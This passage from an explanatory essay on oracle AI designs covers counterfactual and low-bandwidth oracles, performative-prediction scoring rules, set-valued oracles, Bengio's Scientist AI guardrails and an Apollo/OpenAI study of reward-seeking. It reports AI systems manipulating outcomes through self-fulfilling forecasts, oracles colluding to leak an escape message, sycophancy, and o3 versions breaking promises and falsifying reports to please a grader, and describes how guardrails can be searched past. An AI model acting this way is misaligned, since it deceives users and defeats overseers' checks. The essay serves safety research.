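To test the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had an "unread profit" between 0 and 25, which it earned if no forecast was published. When people could read the forecast, the actual profit was 70% of the unread profit plus 60% of the forecast. For the company with an unread profit of 6, the trained oracle answers 6, and the actual profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast that stayed correct after publication would have to be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error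 went to zero in the erased episodes but not in the others, because once it has learned the unread profits, every profitable company earns 30% more than its forecast when people read it.

By design, the oracle describes a world in which nobody has read its answer. The more people rely on it, the less that world resembles the real one. One reader in 2012 imagined governments and businesses becoming so dependent on Predictors that every forecast would be "in a Predictor-free world, the economy crashes". Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions altogether, because anyone who asks one and reads the answer knows that the assumption behind it is false.

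The method also has practical drawbacks. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a 2019 post by Wei Dai, describes the idea in machine-learning terms, with the erased episodes as the training data. If 1% of answers are erased, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions. Someone must also be able to find the correct answer while the oracle's answer stays hidden. For example, asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when they never see the oracle's forecast.

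People will also be tempted to ask again after an erasure, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. If the first oracle predicts that its users will consult a second one, its answer describes a world in which they read the second answer, and the loop returns. Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, writing on the Alignment Forum as Rubi and Johannes, point out that competing companies could cause the same problem without breaking any rule. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world where its own answer is hidden but the other's is public. Each must therefore account for the other's forecast, and the two forecasts are consistent only at a fixed point. Erasing both answers on the same occasions would help, but the companies would have to coordinate.

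### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. The most extreme version answers only yes or no. People always read the answer, so no training episodes are lost, and the safety comes from leaving dangerous messages off the list.

The designers must settle the oracle's reward for each answer before they ask the next question. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Using several oracles carries the same risk. Suppose any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which allows 32 answers, but a question has 1,024 possible answers. The designers could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can't check the first half before they receive the second, the two oracles could each supply half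 of a 10-bit message that gets them released. Good questions therefore break down into small parts that people can verify one at a time.

Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers doesn't stop its predictions from affecting their own outcomes. In the bank example, "yes, it will fail" would be right 99% of the time and "no" would be right 95% of the time, so an oracle rewarded for being right would answer yes and cause the failure. The paper recommends asking questions whose answers don't depend on whether anyone knows them, or at least questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The bank question fails even the second test, because "no" would be the best answer if it weren't published. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by predicting it.

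Some questions need a comparison before anyone can score the answer. If a funder asks which research project is most likely to succeed and funds only that one, there is nothing to compare it with. "A taxonomy of Oracle AIs" suggests also funding a project picked at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. The funder can judge the difference subjectively, so the oracle can help with goals that nobody knows how to write down.

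### Removing the reward for steering

Other researchers have changed the scoring instead. An early paper, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. It also presented a simple class of rules for yes-or-no questions that avoids this in a model where the user can audit the expert.

Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts. A government could ask how many infections to expect with social distancing and how many without it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) showed that each question has a single correct answer if the forecast affects infections only through the government's choice, and nothing else influences both the choice and the infections.

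But the forecaster may then gain by lying about the option that nobody takes. In one example, adapted from earlier work, a decision-maker wants an event to happen and picks whichever of two options has the higher forecast. The event's true chance is 0.5 under one option and 0.25 under the other. An honest forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.25, because the decision-maker picks the better option. If the forecaster claims that the better option has a chance of only 0.2, the decision-maker picks the worse one, and the expected penalty falls to 0.1875. Nobody discovers the lie, because nobody tries the better option. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent such incentives in general.

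One solution is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. The decision-maker must then specify what counts as a good outcome. With a powerful oracle, this brings back the problem of specifying human values.

Boeken and colleagues propose another scoring method, which penalizes the forecaster only for the distance between the forecast and the true chance, not for the outcome's unpredictability. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 would then both receive no penalty, so the predictor would no longer gain by causing the failure, though it wouldn't gain by preventing it either. The method also has to estimate the true chance from at least two outcomes under the same forecast and the same action. That may be possible for traffic on a busy road, but not for the failure of a particular bank, which happens only once.

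Hudson instead has two or more predictors compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards an easy question, because the question becomes easier for every predictor. Hudson proved that, with a suitable rule for choosing between options, in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best option and every predictor is honest about that option. The main proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. In a toy experiment, this training prevented manipulation. It also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster and more fully than just taking away the incentive.

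### Answering with a set of values

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, thinks these efforts are partly misguided, because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answers. He worries that when several answers would be self-fulfilling, a capable system could choose among them to pursue hidden aims. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, with the set determined by a rule fixed in advance.

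The rule allows for readers who believe only part of the answer, such as someone who hears "0.1 or 0.9", decides to believe 0.9, and acts on it. Heitzig therefore requires the reported set to contain every probability that could come true if readers adopted some part of the set, and no others. The parts include the empty set, which stands for the oracle declining to answer. Many sets may satisfy this requirement, and the oracle must report the smallest.

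A smallest set always exists. Enlarging a set can only add possible reactions, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a process with this property has a smallest fixed point. If the forecast has no influence, the set contains just the ordinary forecast. In the bank example, again with a risk of 0.05 when there is no forecast, the smallest set contains only 0.05, because declining to answer and announcing 0.05 both lead to 0.05. The set does not include the other fixed point, 0.99.

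Heitzig proved a simpler result for oracles that may only report intervals. It requires that the true chance never fall or jump as the announced probability rises, and that the reaction to a range of values lie within the range of reactions to the individual values in it. The oracle's answer is then the interval between the chance without a forecast and the fixed point that people would reach by starting from that chance and repeatedly updating the forecast.

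In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Without a forecast, the chance is 0.4. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would come true if the oracle announced it. If both conditions held, the oracle would answer "0.1 to 0.4". But ambiguity unsettles the founder, which breaks the second condition, so the smallest set runs from 0.1 to about 0.26, with scattered points up to 0.4. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because repeated updating from 0.4 leads down to 0.1. Heitzig also describes a version that must include every self-fulfilling value, but its answer here is "0.1 to 0.9", which is too wide to help the founder much.

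Someone still has to choose between these versions, but they can do so openly and before anyone asks a question. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which code outside the predictor decides what to release, and Heitzig offers the rule as a tie-breaker for that system.

The harder problem is that the rule requires an estimate of how people would react to every answer the oracle might give, but we can observe only their reaction to the answer it does give. Heitzig lists this as an open question. A system with hidden aims could pursue them by distorting those estimates, and the rule, even if applied correctly, would then produce the wrong set.

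## Can a question-answerer have no goals?

Muehlhauser defined his Oracular non-AIs as having no goals, but whether anyone could build a very capable one is a separate question, which people were already arguing about before he wrote his post.

### Search, goals and tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the idea of a goal-free oracle in his essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). People who reinvented the oracle idea usually told him that an oracle would need no goals because it would only answer questions. He replied that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. Good answers to a hard question are a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so finding one takes powerful optimisation. That optimisation also has to include planning what to learn and, as he imagined it, improving the AI's own code.

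Yudkowsky thought people overlook the goals involved in answering a question because answering feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything, but they had earlier bought the watch and, as an infant, learned to use their body.

Some people then suggested giving the oracle the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers. Yudkowsky pointed out that a running computer always has other effects, since even a spinning hard drive slightly moves nearby objects. If every such effect counts as infinitely bad, all the machine's options are equally bad and the goal gives it no guidance. Its designers would have to define which effects matter, which he considered a substantial Friendly AI problem.

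Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended the opposite view in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* in May 2012, two months after Muehlhauser's post. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user decides whether to take it, and Karnofsky saw no reason for the program to trick anyone. He called such a system a tool and thought a far more capable AI could work the same way. Tools and agents both calculate which action scores best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user with its likely results and some alternatives. Karnofsky regarded an oracle that has the goal of answering questions as an agent rather than a tool.

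Yudkowsky replied the following month that much of the difficulty lies in the display step. A driver can take in a route at a glance, and the programmers know that drivers care about travel time. But a plan for curing a disease could have millions of consequences, and the system would have to select a few to show. To select well, it would need information about which ones people care about.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguished searching for an answer from choosing an answer for its effects. Only the second involves the kind of goal that worries people. A program that searches for a mathematical proof may try billions of steps without having such a goal, because it tests only whether each step follows from the last. A program would have one if it predicted what mathematicians would do after reading each possible proof, then printed the proof whose results it preferred.

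Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs a further premise, that a search powerful enough to find excellent answers will also favour answers for their effects. This could happen if the system plans to acquire information or computing power, as he assumed it would, but it doesn't follow from the need to search. Karnofsky's argument needs the premises that the system doesn't select its scores or display for their effect on the user, and that the user can judge what it displays. Even if Byrnes is right that searching for good answers differs from searching for answers with particular effects, developers need a way to train a system that does only the first.

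### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a question-answerer without goals is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the research organisation LawZero. Bengio and colleagues trace the hidden goals of current AI systems to two sources. Models learn to imitate human text, so they may also imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people like, which favours answers that influence people.

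To address the first source, the researchers would relabel the training text. A program would turn the text into statements that are either true or false, and mark each one as a fact or a "communication act". Facts include direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. For example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes the true statement that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said this in 2025.

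The predictor then has to explain these records. When someone makes a claim, the explanations it considers must include that the claim is true. Users can therefore ask how likely the claim is to be true instead of what a person would say about it. If a character in a story begs not to be switched off, the predictor uses the words as evidence about the story and its author, and does not learn to beg.

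This works only if the predictor interprets factual statements as intended, even on subjects where its data contain little except people's opinions. The researchers expect it to, because one fact about a chemical can explain what many people write about that chemical, but they say this assumption needs testing. They specify what the relabelling program must do but don't provide one.

To address the second source, developers would train the predictor without regard to the consequences of its answers. They would fix the data in advance and score the predictor on how closely its probabilities match those that the data support, given its starting assumptions. They could not use what happens after people read its answers to adjust it or to choose between versions of it. The predictor could still learn to forecast the effects of its answers.

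Bengio and colleagues illustrate their formal version of this condition with a point that moves one step left or right along a line. The predictor announces the chance of a step to the right, and any announcement between 25% and 75% makes itself true, so a predictor could use its forecasts to steer the point. Here the condition requires it to treat left and right alike, so if it pushes right at −3, it must push equally hard to the left at +3. It therefore can't steer the point to +5 from every position, because that would take a push to the right at both places. The researchers acknowledge that the predictor could still steer the point to zero under their condition.

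Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it raises the odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen amount, even though a guardrail withholds answers that it forecasts to be harmful. The theorem is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. As a made-up example, if one such predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

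The proof is short, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the argument that C and R are small. Nobody can calculate either one directly. The researchers expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

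But a neural network's errors are often related. If the network fails to recognise one form of manipulation, it could make the same mistake with every user. The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but the argument for a tiny R is much weaker if they aren't. Finding no dangerous predictors in testing wouldn't confirm that R is small, though finding many could refute it.

The theorem also doesn't cover several dangers raised earlier in the debate. People could misuse honest answers or design questions to mislead the predictor. The predictor could also make mistakes because it lacks data, such as failing to foresee that a useful microbe will turn out to be deadly.

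### From predictor to agent

Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not stop anyone from making the predictor part of an agent. Bengio plans to do this himself. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said he had focused too much on non-agentic predictors when presenting the idea, while "what the world is demanding and building" is agents.

Bengio would first use the predictor as a guardrail for existing agents. Before an untrusted agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability of various harms, and the system would block the action if the risk were too high. Later, the predictor could become the basis of an agent. A program would query it for the probability that each possible action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then use the results to choose one. Bengio said that the same mathematics could provide similar guarantees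 for this agent, but the paper he and his colleagues published afterwards leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

The guarantees may not carry over, because an agent that compares thousands of actions and takes the one with the best forecast will tend to pick actions the predictor has wrongly judged to be good. The theorem depends on dangerous errors being rare, and this agent would in effect search for them. A guardrail has the same weakness if the untrusted agent can keep proposing actions until one passes. The researchers accept that defining harm well enough to withstand this kind of search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, although they think a guardrail can work with an imperfect definition.

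Wiblin also reports criticisms that the approach would be less technically solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter. He doubted Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI could be more capable than current systems, since AI companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio answered that the companies are preoccupied with small improvements that keep them competitive, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier model would cost billions. Bengio thinks the stakes justify trying even if success isn't assured. That is a good argument for funding the research, but it doesn't show that the approach would be technically solid or arrive in time.

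### What models learn from their judges

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that an oracle would learn to manipulate the humans judging its answers if they rewarded it for those answers. Current models provide some evidence about this, because developers train them partly on human ratings and automated scores.

One symptom is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments also rated the sycophantic answers higher. Developers who train a model on such ratings will therefore reward flattery, whether or not they intend to.

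Sycophancy alone doesn't show that a model takes its judges into account, since the model could have learned flattery as a habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested more directly whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs.

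Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. For the second copy, they swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared the results. If each copy writes in the style that its documents said the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. The documents gave users a different preference because a model trained only on claims about the grader might treat the grader's preference as the users' preference too.

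To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that model, which started with a bias towards the grader.

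The researchers then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average. The versions differed much less in how they handled conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

The largest effect concerned honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the rates at which models broke the promise:

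| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested a model that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, it shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

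These experiments mostly concern coding, and the o3 versions tested were not the ones OpenAI released. The increase was also weaker and less certain on some tasks. But the tendency can affect answers to simple questions too. In an example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked a late version for a random odd number. Stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

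This evidence shows models choosing outputs to suit a grader, which is enough to make their answers unreliable, but it doesn't show a model trying to change its graders or gain power over them. It also supports Bengio's diagnosis that rewarding approval is a problem, and gives a reason to avoid such rewards when building an oracle. His alternative has not yet been tested at full scale.

### Do oracles stay oracles?

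Even if someone builds a goal-free oracle, its owners may not want to keep it that way. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. Agents are more useful, because they can act without waiting for a slow and expensive human. They can also become more intelligent, because they can learn which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to look something up.

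By 2026 the industry had moved a long way in this direction. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes the change from models that answer a single question to agents that repeatedly observe, think and act, often with outside tools. ReAct, an early method that alternates reasoning with actions, did better than reasoning or acting alone on tasks that required knowledge and on tasks that required decisions. Acting helped the models find answers, which supports Branwen's second reason.

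Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can gather information without giving its predictor any goals. Ordinary code that people can inspect could run searches and simulations, as long as it does so only to make the current answer more accurate. This answers part of Branwen's second reason but little of the first, because a company that wants an AI to do a job will still prefer one that doesn't stop for approval at every step.

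Turning an oracle into an agent may also be fairly easy. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines an ideal predictor with planning. They report that most of the agent's ability could in principle come from the predictor, and that adding planning software to an increasingly general predictor is a possible way to build a general agent.

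Muehlhauser noted that an oracle's answers are actions, sent through a narrow channel. In a persistent world, they also affect what people ask next. Developers could therefore turn an oracle into an agent without giving it any new way to act, by rewarding it for what happens after people read its answers. A company would do this if it trained a chatbot to keep users coming back.

A safe oracle also doesn't stop anyone else from building an unsafe agent. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* made this objection in 2008, predicting that the owners of an oracle would soon be overrun by somebody else's robots. Another replied that if AI researchers can cooperate at all, they can agree to build only oracles. A third pointed out that nobody yet knew whose cooperation would be needed.

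Bengio told Wiblin that technical safety is not enough, because somebody could remove the guardrail or tell an AI to fend for itself. He therefore also wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.
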